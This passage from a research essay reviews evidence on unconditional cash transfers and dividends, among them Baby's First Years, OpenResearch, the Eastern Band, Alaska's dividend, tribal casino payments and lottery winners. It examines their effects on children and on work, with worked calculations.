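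*Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth* (Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) found that mothers who received $333 a month spent more on goods for their children and more time on early learning activities. *Unconditional Cash Transfers and Maternal Assessments of Children's Health, Nutrition, and Sleep* (Sperber, Gennetian and colleagues, 2023) found that two-year-olds ate more fresh produce, but their health and sleep did not improve. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* (Magnuson, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) found no significant fall in the hardship mothers reported, and small, mostly insignificant increases in their distress. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether calmer parents help children, because the money did not make these parents noticeably calmer.

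The newest result is more positive but hard to interpret. Raffington, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a randomized controlled trial of unconditional cash transfers*, analysed saliva from 735 of the children at age 4, using chemical marks on DNA to estimate how fast their bodies were ageing. The estimated pace was 0.17 standard deviations slower in the $333 group. In adults, a slower pace predicts less disease and a longer life, but in these children it was unrelated to weight, health, vocabulary or executive function. The team had planned four main tests, two for children and two for mothers, and only this one came out as predicted. If the money did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. In September 2026 a paper with the main results at age 6 was still under review.

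### OpenResearch's $1,000 a month

The second trial paid three times as much. OpenResearch, a non-profit research organization, recruited 3,000 adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois with household incomes up to three times the poverty line. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50. The original aim was to find ways to soften job losses from AI, the project's director, Elizabeth Rhodes, told Michelle Onello in *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*

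In the first employment results, Vivalt and colleagues (2024) estimated that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and that their labour force participation fell by 2 percentage points. Miller and colleagues (2024) found no improvement in physical health. Recipients were less stressed and distressed in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second, while they were still receiving $1,000 a month.

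The recipients spread the money over many uses. The 19th (2024), a news site, reported that they spent $67 more a month on food, $52 more on rent and $50 more on transport than the comparison group. These increases add up to $169 of the extra $950. They also spent about 26 percent more on helping other people, usually relatives.

More than 4,000 children lived in these households. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found that spending on children's items rose by 12.6 percent. Parenting scores improved by only about 0.05 standard deviations, mostly because parents supervised their children more closely. The gains were larger among parents below the poverty line. School records showed no consistent effect on attendance, repeated grades or discipline. About 600 children were old enough for college, too few to detect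 anything but a large change in enrolment.

Parents who received $1,000 also described their children as more stressed and difficult, especially those aged 5 to 17. Krause and colleagues suggest that parents who watch their children more closely notice more problems. This is plausible, but Eastern Band parents also reported closer supervision, and they reported fewer problems. If supervision does make parents notice more, the Eastern Band children must have improved more than their parents reported. If it doesn't, the OpenResearch children may really have become more stressed and difficult.

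Other American trials found gains mainly in things parents can buy immediately. Krause and colleagues describe one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid low-income households $400 a month for nine months during the pandemic. Fewer parents said their children lacked food, but school attendance did not change. In Los Angeles, parents who received $1,000 a month were more likely to have children in after-school sports or lessons. Some gains also end when the payments stop. In New York's Family Rewards programme, payments raised families' monthly income by about 22 percent, but the *Annual Research Review* notes that the effect on income and poverty did not persist afterwards.

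### Swedish lottery winners

Lotteries offer evidence on much larger sums. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini et al., 2016) compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. It reports effects per million kronor, roughly $140,000. Winning did not make adults live longer, though it may have slightly reduced their use of mental health drugs. The effects on children's school performance and skills were close to zero, with narrow margins of error. Children used more health care in the years after a win, and their risk of obesity may have fallen.

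Akee and colleagues give several reasons why the Swedish lottery results might not contradict their own findings. A lottery prize is rare and paid once, whereas the Eastern Band's dividend is regular and permanent. Swedish records contain no information on how family members get along. The Swedish measure of personality came from the army's draft assessment, which tested for leadership and teamwork and covered only young men. Some other studies have found that extra money improves behaviour in girls but not boys.

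The Swedish lottery study's best explanation for its small effects is that Sweden already gives poor children good health care and schooling, leaving fewer problems for extra money to solve. Its points about measurement are less persuasive because they do not explain why school performance did not improve. Few winners were poor enough to resemble the Eastern Band families, so the study is better evidence about giving money to ordinary households in a rich welfare state than about relieving poverty.

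| Study | Payment | Length | Children | Main result for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Band | About $3,500 a year per household | Permanent | Aged 9 to 13 when the survey began | Fewer symptoms and more schooling |
| Baby's First Years | $333 a month | 76 months | From birth | No detected effect on seven outcomes at age 4 |
| OpenResearch | $1,000 a month | 3 years | All ages | No consistent effect at school; parents reported more difficulties |
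| Swedish lottery | Prizes of widely varying size | Mostly a single win | Various ages | Little effect on schooling or skills |

### Would permanent money work better?

Families may treat a payment differently if they expect it for life. A permanent $3,500 a year adds up to $140,000 over 40 years, before interest, while OpenResearch's recipients got $36,000 in total. A parent who can count on the dividend might move to a better district or leave a bad job, while one whose payments end in three years might save the money or pay off a debt.

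But the total value cannot be the whole explanation, because a million-kronor prize is worth about as much as those 40 years of dividends. Temporary money has also helped children in some studies. Akee and colleagues cite research on Mothers' Pensions, an early American programme that raised poor single mothers' incomes by up to 25 percent, usually for about three years, and improved their children's education and health. Krause and colleagues cite Barr and colleagues, who found that a larger tax refund in a baby's first year led to better schooling and earnings much later.

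The stress results also don't settle whether permanence explains the difference. In the OpenResearch trial, the reduction in stress faded in the second year, well before the payments were due to stop, which looks more like people getting used to the money than dreading its end. The benefits of a permanent dividend could fade in the same way, but the Eastern Band's estimated effects on children grew over four years. None of these American trials paid anyone for life, so permanence remains a reasonable explanation that nobody has properly tested.

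### Community, age and poverty

In the Eastern Band, a recipient's adult relatives in the tribe received the dividend too. In a trial, a woman who gets $1,000 a month may be the only person in her family with spare cash, and her brother may ask for some of it, leaving less for her own household. OpenResearch's recipients gave more help to others, which fits this explanation. But Akee and colleagues found similar effects on and off the reservation for most outcomes, so children did not seem to need a whole neighbourhood of recipients around them to benefit.

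Age could explain the Baby's First Years result. Many of the Eastern Band's reported benefits concern behaviour such as skipping school or getting arrested, which does not apply to four-year-olds. But the OpenResearch households included many school-age children and teenagers, who did not do noticeably better. An effect limited to teenagers could still be hard to see in that trial, because the average child in it was about seven.

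Deeper poverty in the 1990s does not convincingly explain the difference. Mothers in Baby's First Years reported household incomes of just over $20,000. American Indian households in North Carolina had slightly more than that before the casino, and a dollar bought much more in the 1990s. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies testing effects of cash transfers* (2026) found that payments in poorer countries helped children's thinking and social skills more when they were a larger share of income, but the shares were similar in Baby's First Years and North Carolina.

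Other public support may matter more. Noble and colleagues estimate that mothers in their trial were eligible for about $15,000 in tax credits and pandemic payments in 2021, roughly double the year before. An extra $3,756 might do less for a family that has just received $15,000. The pandemic also disrupted schools and childcare during both large trials, but this probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The effects on parents' spending and time with their children were about the same before, during and after the pandemic, and the health and development that mothers reported didn't improve in any of those periods.

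### Effects that appear late

Childhood programmes sometimes show little effect at first but produce benefits in adulthood. The studies of Mothers' Pensions and infant tax refunds suggest that cash can do this too, and slower ageing at age 4 could be an early sign. But Hawkins and colleagues (2024), cited by Krause and colleagues, studied a large cash benefit for low-birthweight babies in poor families and found no effect on health or education in childhood, or on economic success later.

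Benefits could still appear later for the children in Baby's First Years, who will not turn 18 until 2036 or 2037. But a delay would not explain why the trial's results differ from the Eastern Band results, because behaviour in the Eastern Band improved within a year of the first payment.

### What came with the dividend

Besides their parents' payments, the Eastern Band's children had expanded tribal services, which may have contributed to their results in adulthood. The trust money gave teenagers a reason to finish high school that the two large trials did not offer. The review of poorer countries also found slightly larger effects on children's development when families had to meet conditions, such as sending children to school.

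Noble and colleagues raise the same problem with other research on income and children. American tax credits for low earners require parents to work, and food stamps pay only for food, so studies of these programmes cannot isolate the effect of money. Income might help children mainly when combined with something else.

### Chance and selective reporting

Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dividend truly improves behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations and that a small study has a standard error (a measure of random variation in its estimate) of 0.12. The estimate has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant:

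smallest significant estimate = 1.96 × 0.12 = 0.235

Any statistically significant improvement estimated by this study would be more than twice the true effect, even if the researchers acted honestly. A larger trial might then estimate 0.10, and people would wonder why the effect had shrunk.

The Eastern Band results come from about 350 American Indian children, and the survey began before anyone knew there would be a dividend. Researchers therefore chose which outcomes, ages and subgroups to examine after much of the data existed. This gave them many opportunities to find a favorable result by chance, even if they weren't looking for one. Chance could also explain why the benefits appear in different outcomes at different ages. Both large trials registered their main plans in advance, although OpenResearch amended some of its plans along the way.

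### How much should the trials count?

Akee and colleagues make a serious case that money helps children. They measured the same children before and after the payments began and found that the children's self-reported emotions improved, as did relationships between parents. Other natural experiments, including several on tax credits, also found benefits for children. Because of this earlier research, the Baby's First Years team expected an effect of at least 0.20 standard deviations.

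Sceptics reply that those studies never isolated the effect of the money, and that the benefits mostly disappeared when researchers did isolate it. AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that the Baby's First Years result should not have surprised anyone, though it accepts that results could differ in more normal times.

If several studies measure the same effect, a standard way to combine them is to weight each by 1 ÷ (standard error)². Suppose that a natural experiment estimates an improvement of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and a trial estimates zero with a standard error of 0.07. These figures are invented, but they show roughly how such a disagreement works out:

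combined estimate = (100 × 0.30 + 204 × 0) ÷ (100 + 204) = about 0.10

The natural experiment deserves even less weight than this if its comparison group might be misleading, because the standard error covers only random variation. But it deserves more weight if the question is about a permanent dividend, which the trials did not test.

The trials are the better guide to a payment of a few hundred dollars a month that lasts a few years, and they suggest little measurable change in children while it lasts. The Eastern Band remains the most relevant case for a dividend that continues throughout childhood, though the benefits would probably be well below the published estimates. The schooling result is the least reliable of these because the trust rule could also explain it.

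## Do people work less when everyone receives a dividend?

Economists expect a dividend to affect work in two opposite ways. People who value free time may use some of the money to work less. Recipients also spend the money, so local businesses may need more staff. If only one cook in Anchorage received a dividend, she might drop a shift. When the whole city receives one, more people eat out, and her restaurant may offer her extra shifts or hire a second cook.

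Lottery studies and most cash trials mainly measure the first effect, while Alaska's employment figures combine both.

### How much work does a dollar replace?

The earnings response is how many cents of earnings people give up for each extra dollar of unearned income. Estimates vary widely, and most come from studies of lottery winners. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s and estimated a response of about 11 cents. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used administrative records and estimated about 50 cents per household.

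Suppose that two parents and two children each receive a dividend of $1,500, or $6,000 in all, and that the parents earn $20 an hour. Ignoring taxes:

fall in earnings = earnings response × $6,000

| Earnings response | Fall in yearly earnings | Rise in total income | Hours of work given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cents | $660 | $5,340 | 33 |
| 50 cents | $3,000 | $3,000 | 150 |

At the low end, the parents together work about four days less per year. At the high end, they give up almost four weeks of one full-time job. These are averages, so a fall of 150 hours per household could mean that every parent works slightly less, or that one full-time worker quits in every 14 households. Researchers therefore measure both how many people work and how many hours they work.

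The OpenResearch trial falls nearer the low end. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues estimated in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients' other income fell by about $2,000 a year. Recipients were paid $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so their other income fell by about 18 cents for each extra dollar they were paid.

### Part-time work in Alaska

Jones and Marinescu found that from 1982 to 2014, Alaska's employment rate was on average only 0.1 percentage points higher than that of a blend of other states used for comparison. The share of people aged 16 and over who worked part-time was 1.8 points higher in Alaska, a difference equal to 17 percent of the share before the dividend.

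Some Alaskans may have moved from full-time to part-time jobs. Workers averaged an estimated 0.8 fewer hours a week than those in the comparison group, from a base of about 38, but this difference was not statistically significant. Part-time work rose most among married women, by 3.5 percentage points. Among men it rose by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

But people who had not been working may also have taken part-time jobs. The more plausible explanation depends on the comparison. The table shows how the estimates, in percentage points, change with the method.

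| Comparison | Employment rate | Share working part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates, with a separate blend of states for each outcome | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| One blend for both outcomes | +3.2 | +1.1 |
| Blends that also match Alaska's oil production | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Blends that also match migration in each year | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| First four years of the dividend only | +2.6 | +0.3 |

If both outcomes use the same blend, full-time work rises by about 2.1 points (3.2 − 1.1), which would mean part-time jobs did not replace full-time ones. The main estimates suggest they did, so it is unclear whether people switched to part-time work.

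In a 2017 survey of Alaskans that Jones and Marinescu cite, 55 percent said the dividend had no effect on work incentives or willingness to work, 21 percent said it had a positive effect and 16 percent said it had a negative effect. People may not notice small changes in their own habits, but if the dividend had led many to stop working, more would probably have reported a negative effect.

### Can spending make up for the lost work?

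Studies of individuals predict that a dividend would reduce employment at least slightly. Jones and Marinescu suggest that spending by recipients created enough jobs to offset most of this loss, and use estimates from other research to check whether this is plausible.

For the individual response they use Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, whose study of Swedish lotteries implies that $140,000 lowers the chance of working by 2 percentage points. An average Alaskan household received $3,962 a year. Over a lifetime of 79 years, with interest at 3 percent, that is worth $119,309 today:

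individual effect = −2.0 × ($119,309 ÷ $140,000) = −1.7 points

For the demand effect, they assume that Alaskans spend half of each dividend, that 69 percent of this spending stays in the state, and that every $100,000 of spending creates 1.9 jobs. The average dividend was $1,495 per person in 2010 dollars:

demand effect = 0.5 × 0.69 × 1.9 × ($1,495 ÷ $100,000) = 0.0098 jobs per person, or about +1.0 point

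total effect = −1.7 + 1.0 = −0.7 points

A fall of 0.7 points is close to the estimated change of +0.1, but this does not prove that the demand effect exists, because the estimate's confidence interval of −3.0 to +3.3 points also includes −1.7, the prediction with no demand effect. A stricter test in the Jones and Marinescu appendix, which compares Alaska only with other states in 1982 and omits the false starting dates, gives a wider interval of −6.2 to +6.4 points.

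Even a much more pessimistic prediction is hard to rule out. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the model built by Golosov and colleagues predicts that total earnings would fall by at least 52 cents for every dollar of universal basic income. Alaska's dividends have averaged 7.25 percent of the state's labour income, so by this estimate earnings would fall by about 3.8 percent. If the entire loss came from people leaving work, the employment rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points, which is just inside the interval of −3.0 to +3.3.

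The calculation by Jones and Marinescu also depends on its assumptions. A worker with 40 years left to live can expect dividends worth about $92,000, and using that figure reduces the individual effect to −1.3 points. If people eventually spend the whole dividend instead of half, the demand effect doubles to 2.0 points. With both changes, the total becomes +0.7 points. But the figure of 1.9 jobs comes largely from research on government spending during the recession that began in 2007, when many people were looking for work. In normal times the same spending would probably create fewer jobs, and if it created half as many, the original total would be −1.2 points.

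The increases of around 3 points in some comparisons are too large for added demand to explain. If individuals' responses reduced employment by 1.7 points, demand would have to raise it by almost 5 points to produce a 3-point increase, about five times the calculated effect. Jones and Marinescu allow that spending may create more jobs than earlier studies found, but it seems more likely that those comparisons reflect other changes in Alaska's economy.

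A trial in Kenya by Egger and colleagues, which Jones and Marinescu cite, provides better evidence that payments can raise demand. The researchers randomized payments worth 15 percent of the local economy across villages. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.60, and employment did not fall. However, poor Kenyan villages are very different from Alaska and may have had more idle workers and equipment.

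The effect on local demand also depends on where the money comes from. Alaska's fund invests mostly outside the state, so the dividend brings in money that local businesses would not otherwise receive. Visitors' losses at a tribal casino also bring outside money to a reservation. A dividend funded by taxing the people who receive it would add much less to total spending, because the tax would leave them less to spend at the same local businesses. Even in Alaska, the state could have used the fund's income to hire people. Jones and Marinescu estimate that education's share of government spending fell by 7.4 percentage points relative to a weighted average of other states, though that average matched Alaska poorly. If the state gave up some teaching jobs to pay the dividend, the demand effect would be smaller than their calculation implies.

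### Restaurants and exporters

If dividend spending creates jobs, they should appear mainly in businesses that sell to local people. An Anchorage restaurant gains customers when Alaskans receive their dividends, but a company that ships fish to Japan does not. Employees at both may want to work less, so employment should hold up better at the restaurant.

Jones and Marinescu found this pattern. Compared with the stand-in, employment was 4.8 points lower in sectors that mostly sell outside the state and only 0.2 points higher in sectors that sell locally. They call this evidence suggestive because they could not find a good match for either group of sectors.

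The sector comparison adds little to the case for a demand effect because Alaska and its stand-ins were too poorly matched before the dividend began. For the exporting sectors, the stand-in is almost 99 percent Oregon, and the typical gap in those years was already 6.0 points, larger than the estimated effect. If Alaska started 6 points below Oregon and was later 4.8 points below it, these sectors improved relative to Oregon after 1982. For the local sectors, the stand-in is 90 percent West Virginia, and the typical gap before the dividend was 4.4 points.

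### Men and women after the October payment

Bibler and colleagues found that Alaskans change how much they work when the dividend arrives in October, and that men and women respond differently. In the simplest theory of how people plan their lives, the payment's arrival should change nothing, because people would have already adjusted when they learned that the dividend would come every year. The table shows the estimated effect of an extra $1,000 per person, in 2016 dollars, on heads of households and their spouses aged 20 to 55.

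| | Men, October to December | Women, October to February |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | +1.7 percentage points | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Weekly hours of those with a job | −0.3 (not significant) | −1.3 |
| Weekly hours of everyone, with or without a job | +0.4 (not significant) | −1.1 |

Men's employment rose in November and December and returned to normal by January. The increase was larger among men with no children at home (2.7 percentage points). Women kept their jobs but worked fewer hours until February. The reduction was largest among women with a child aged five or under, who worked over two hours less per week. Some also appear to have switched from full-time to part-time jobs, but this result is only marginally significant.

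Bibler and colleagues consider the rise in men's employment the most direct evidence so far that a universal payment creates jobs. The 2017 dividend totaled $651 million, almost the same as the annual payroll of Alaska's manufacturers, and most of it arrived within days. Earlier research found that men change their working hours little when their income rises, so higher demand for workers could show up more clearly among them.

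The researchers also mention another possible explanation, that some men need money before they can take a job. For example, a man whose truck has broken down might use his dividend to repair it and then accept work across town. Employment would then rise even if local businesses had no more customers. The data are not enough to tell this effect apart from higher demand, and the two could happen together.

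The results look specific to Alaska. When Bibler and colleagues ran the same analysis for every other state, none showed as large a rise in men's employment or as large a fall in working women's hours. Including other states as a comparison group reduced the estimated rise for men to about 1.1 percentage points and the estimated fall for women to about 0.8 hours, but both remained statistically significant.

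For men and women together, an extra $1,000 reduced total hours by 1.9 percent for about five months, or 0.8 percent over the year. This can be turned into a rough earnings response for a family of four with two adults, who would receive an extra $4,000. Total hours fell by 0.57 per adult per week:

hours given up = 0.57 × 2 adults × 22 weeks = about 25

earnings given up = 25 × $20 = $500, or about 12 cents per extra dollar

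The result assumes a $20 wage and leaves out any permanent adjustment Alaskans have made to receiving a dividend every year, but it is close to the 11 cents that Imbens and colleagues estimated.

Feinberg and Kuehn estimated that a 10 percent larger dividend reduced work by about 1 percent for both men and women. Their method partly compares large families with small ones.

Two different methods suggest that women in Alaska work somewhat less because of the dividend. The effect appeared among married women in the long-run comparison, while Bibler and colleagues found similar reductions among single and married women and a larger one among mothers of small children. If those mothers spent the extra time with their children, working less may have had benefits that employment figures don't measure.

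### Tax records from reservations

The tax-record study of many tribes, which Akee and colleagues presented at a conference, examined larger payments. It covered people who were 18 to 49 in 1989 and lived on or next to tribal land. When a tribe introduced a dividend, American Indians' employment fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to their neighbours', while their incomes rose by about 15 percent. When the researchers compared American Indians only with one another, employment fell by 1.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.1.

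The smaller estimate is more believable. In the comparison with neighbours, opening a casino also appears to reduce American Indians' employment by 4.4 points, even though casinos create jobs. American Indians' employment may have been falling relative to their neighbours' for other reasons in those decades, and some of that decline could be included in the estimated effects of casinos and dividends. Among American Indians alone, the estimated casino effect was only −0.7 points and not statistically significant.

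In this study, people count as employed if they have certain tax forms on file. Employers report wages on a W-2, while a 1099 covers other income, such as a contractor's fees. Someone who leaves a casino job to sell crafts for cash would seem to have stopped working. Tribes also report taxable dividends on a kind of 1099, so if the researchers counted those forms, a member who had quit work could still appear employed.

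It is also unclear how the researchers defined employment before 2005. They had W-2s and 1099s only from that year, but they analysed employment in about 22 years for each person. In their summary, they describe the measure as the probability of filing a tax return. A full paper would need to explain how they measured work before 2005 and whether the results are the same from 2005 onwards.

Early retirement could explain some of the fall. The people in the study were 46 to 77 by the last year of data, and a dividend might allow someone to stop working at 60 instead of 63. Early retirement would matter less for the economy than young adults never starting work, but the researchers did not report results by age. Among American Indians who had children at home in 1989, the estimated fall was 1.2 points and not statistically significant.

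Members who live away from tribal land receive the same dividend but are less affected by the local economy, which makes them a useful comparison. Among people who lived away from tribal land in 1989, a dividend raised income by about 7 or 8 percent. Employment rose by 0.2 percentage points among those without children and fell by 0.7 percentage points among those with children, and neither change was statistically significant.

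One possible reason for the difference is that the dividend was a larger share of income on reservations, where wages were lower. Another is that a tribe that distributes profits has less to spend on clinics, schools and other services that employ people. Employment on the reservation could then fall even if no member chose to work less. But the difference is uncertain. For tribal members who had children and lived off reservations, the margin of error extends to a fall of 1.9 points, about the same as the estimate for reservations.

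We also can't calculate an earnings response from these records, because tribes keep the size of their payments secret. American Indian adults in places with a casino had an average income of about $17,000, so a 15 percent rise is roughly $2,600. If their tribe paid each of them $3,000, their earnings fell by about $400, or 13 cents for each dollar the tribe paid. If it paid $5,000, their earnings fell by about $2,400, or 48 cents per dollar.

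### Parents in North Carolina

The Eastern Band studies found no change in parents' work. The review *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income* also reports no effect on fathers' participation in the labour force. These results are consistent with the tax records, because the margin of error for mothers is wide enough to include a fall of 1.8 or 3.8 points. Parents with children at home may also have had less freedom to stop working than older members whose children had left.

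Jobs at the casino could also have masked a small drop in work, if parents who would otherwise have cut their hours found better jobs there. Comparing them with neighbours would only partly correct for this if the tribe preferred to hire its own members.

Across these cases, a supplement of one or two thousand dollars per person does not appear to make many people stop working, though it likely reduces work slightly. In Alaska the reduction is probably 1 or 2 percent of total hours, mostly from women who keep their jobs but work less. Tribal payments may have led a few people in every hundred to leave formal work, at least on reservations. It is still unknown how much recipients' spending offsets these losses by creating demand for workers.

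All of these people could also look for paid work, and most of those who wanted it had it. Even on reservations, about 77 percent of American Indians in the labour force had jobs in 2010. The studies measure how much paid work people give up when they receive a supplement, not how they would live if employers no longer needed them.

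## What happens when the payment is large enough to live on?

Someone who receives a dividend of a few thousand dollars still needs a wage. A few groups have received enough to live on without one. The best studies of large payments follow lottery winners, but most of them won too little to retire on, and researchers have hardly studied the small groups that received the largest dividends.

| Case | Size of the payment | Evidence on work |
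|---|---|---|
| Swedish lottery players | Mostly small prizes, but almost 1,500 of $140,000 or more | Strong: random prizes and official income records |
| American lottery winners | Half won less than about $44,000 | Strong: tax records of 90,731 winners |
| Three Michigan tribes | $60,000 a year per adult in one tribe by 2016 | Weak: census data on a changing membership |
| Shakopee Mdewakanton, Minnesota | About $1 million a year per adult | Very weak: a few press interviews |
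| Citizens of Gulf oil states | Often a full salary | Good statistics, but most of the money requires a job |
| Osage, 1920s | About ten times a typical wage at the peak | Strong on theft and murder, weak on work |
| Nauru, 1970s to 1990s | Royalties, free services and public jobs | Weak: one small country with no comparison group |

### A million dollars a year

The Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux Community owns a large casino near Minneapolis. In the 1970s its members were poor, and some lived in trailers without running water. *$1 Million Each Year for All, as Long as Tribe's Luck Holds* (Williams, 2012) reports that the tribe had 480 members and was paying each adult about $84,000 a month. The article gives the yearly total as $1.08 million, but twelve payments of $84,000 come to $1,008,000. The tribe keeps the amount secret, so the monthly figure comes from a member's 2004 divorce case. Another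 member confirmed in 2012 that it was still correct.

The tribe's president, Stanley Crooks, told Williams, "We have 99.2 percent unemployment," and added that it was entirely voluntary. Taken literally, his figure would leave about four people with jobs, but he was probably half joking, and official unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work. Still, most members may well have had no ordinary job, since none needed one.

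Williams reports that members bred racehorses, hunted big game and took trips that sometimes lasted months. Nearly all families sent their children to private schools. Parents said it was hard to teach the value of money to children who would probably never need to work. There seem to be no published figures on the children's school results, or on addiction or health in the community, so little evidence supports claims that the money ruined members or made them flourish.

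Some members do unpaid or public work. A report by the Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux Community (2020) says a group of members meets monthly to review thousands of requests for donations. MinnPost's *Before, we were invisible* describes the tribe's lobbying in Washington, including on food policy, although few of its own members need help buying food. From 1996 to 2012 the tribe gave away $243.5 million, about half of it to poorer tribes. MPR News' *Shakopee Mdewakanton donate $40 million* (2009) reports that the tribe gave that amount in one year, including $10 million for a university football stadium. These gifts come from the tribe's funds, so they are better evidence about its government than about how members spend their own money.

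The community has therefore kept a working government through many years of very large payments. But most of the evidence comes from the tribe's leaders and its own publications, and a member who was drinking heavily or whose children had dropped out of school would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

Kathryn Rand, who studies tribal gaming, told MinnPost that a Minnesota tribe's success depended on where its reservation happened to be. Since the Shakopee's wealth didn't come from having unusually hard-working members, researchers could in principle learn more by comparing them with the state's three other Dakota communities. These communities have so few people, however, that the comparison could detect only large differences.

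### Three tribes in Michigan

Hill and Groothuis (2012), in *The Effects of Per Capita Tribal Payments on the Fertility, Education*, used the 1990 and 2000 censuses to study the Saginaw Chippewa, the Keweenaw Bay Indian Community and the Pokagon Band of Potawatomi. They concluded that payments led members to work less. They also found what they call weak evidence that payments raised the birth rate, but only among the Saginaw Chippewa.

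The Saginaw Chippewa's payments later became large enough to live on. *Saginaw Chippewa Tribe reduces gaming per capita payments* (2016) reports an adult payment of $60,000 that year, down from $62,400. This is about four times a year's full-time pay at the federal minimum wage, and a couple would receive $120,000.

Unfortunately, the study's method cannot support its conclusions. Half to two-thirds of the members counted in 2000 had enrolled since 1990, as the law professor Bethany Berger pointed out in a comment on Turtle Talk's *Tribal Gaming Per Cap Payments May Decrease Labor Productivity and Increase Fertility* (2013). The study therefore compares two largely different groups of people. Suppose that a tribe has 100 members in 1990 and 60 of them work. By 2000 the same 60 still work, but 200 people have joined, of whom 96 work:

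share working in 1990 = 60 ÷ 100 = 60 percent

share working in 2000 = (60 + 96) ÷ 300 = 52 percent

The employment rate appears to fall by 8 percentage points, though nobody has left a job. The birth rate could rise in the same way if many of the new members were young couples. Payments may have caused the change in membership by giving people with tribal ancestry a reason to enrol. The Pokagon Band adds little evidence, because it did not open a casino until 2007 and could not have paid casino dividends in 2000.

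The conclusion about work may still be right. Another reader of Turtle Talk wrote that her payment let her stay home with her children while her husband worked, and that without it she would probably have had a part-time job. But one comment can't show how the payments affect the average member.

Broader comparisons point the other way, but they could miss a fall in work caused by the dividends. Echols (2018), in *Jackpot! The Employment Effects of Gaming Revenue Allocation Plans*, an undergraduate thesis, found slightly higher employment in 22 counties where a tribe had approval to pay a dividend. But a tribe could make up as little as 5 percent of a county's population, and if one in ten members quit work in such a county, its employment rate would fall by only half a point. The U.S. Census Bureau (2025) reports that labour force participation rose by about 7 percent among American Indian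 women on reservations in the two decades after the 1988 gaming law, compared with 3 percent for women nationally. Casinos were also creating jobs in those years, which could have hidden a fall in work caused by the dividends.

Press accounts sometimes blame small payments for effects that only large ones could plausibly have. The Economist's *Of slots and sloth* (2015) opens with an unemployed father on the Siletz reservation in Oregon, under a headline about casino cash making Native Americans poorer. His payments came to about $1,200 a year, too little to live on, and his household also relied on his girlfriend's welfare payments.

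### What lottery winners do

Cesarini and colleagues studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age. For each $140,000 won, yearly earnings fell by about 5.5 percent of the average. The fall began almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. Winners worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation. More than half of the fall in earnings came from people who kept working.

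One of the Swedish lotteries resembles a dividend large enough to live on, because it paid some winners 10,000 to 50,000 kronor a month (about $1,400 to $7,000) for 10 to 50 years. A typical Swede had about 170,000 kronor a year to spend after tax, so even the smallest monthly prize paid about 70 percent of that. Winners of monthly prizes cut their earnings about as much, relative to the prize's value, as lump-sum winners did.

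A rough calculation shows what this implies for someone who wins 10,000 kronor a month for 25 years. With interest at 2 percent, the prize is worth about 2.34 million kronor today. The estimates above are per million kronor ($140,000):

fall in earnings = 2.34 × 5.5 percent = about 13 percent

fall in the chance of working = 2.34 × 2.0 = about 5 percentage points

By this estimate, most people would keep their jobs even with a guaranteed income not far below a normal one. The calculation uses the average response to prizes of all sizes, so it is only a guide. A 40-year-old winner would also know that the money stops at 65, and might keep working to save.

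Golosov and colleagues found that each $100,000 won lowered an American lottery winner's chance of working by 3.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 points in Sweden. They warn against using estimates from one country to predict behaviour in another.

The results also differ by income. Households in the lowest quarter gave up 31 cents of earnings for each extra dollar, and those in the highest quarter gave up 67 cents. But each $100,000 raised the chance of stopping work altogether by 5.2 percentage points for low-income winners and 2.3 points for high-income winners. Both can be true because low-paid workers have less to give up. A cashier who quits a $15,000 job loses less in earnings than a lawyer who keeps working but goes from $150,000 to $100,000.

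Winners' income from self-employment fell in both countries, although supporters of basic income often hope that recipients will start businesses. Some winners may have used their prizes to start a firm, but on average the money led people to do less paid work, whether for an employer or for themselves.

### Why the response cannot be scaled up

Few of the American winners could have lived on their prizes. The median prize was worth about $1,900 a year if spread over the winner's remaining life, and only about one in ten was worth more than roughly $9,000 a year. The estimate of 52 cents per dollar therefore mainly reflects payments that supplement other income.

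The Becker Friedman Institute applies this estimate to a basic income of $12,000 and average household earnings of about $50,000. Extending the same calculation to larger payments soon produces an impossible answer:

| Yearly payment to the household | Predicted fall in earnings | Earnings left |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $6,240 | $43,760 |
| $60,000 | $31,200 | $18,800 |
| $120,000 | $62,400 | −$12,400 |

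Earnings cannot fall below zero, so the response per dollar has to shrink as payments grow. Among the lottery winners Golosov and colleagues studied, for every $100 won, yearly earnings fell by more than $5.50 for prizes below $300,000 and by less than $1 for prizes above $1 million.

However, a small fall in earnings per dollar received doesn't mean that people keep working. If annual earnings fell by $1 for every $100 won, the winner of a $3 million prize would earn $30,000 a year less, which is most of the average winner's previous wage of about $34,500. A Shakopee member who left a $50,000 job on receiving $1,008,000 a year would give up only 5 cents of earnings per dollar received, less than half the 11 cents that Imbens and colleagues estimated for Massachusetts winners, despite having stopped working completely. For payments this large, the share of people who work is a more useful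 measure.

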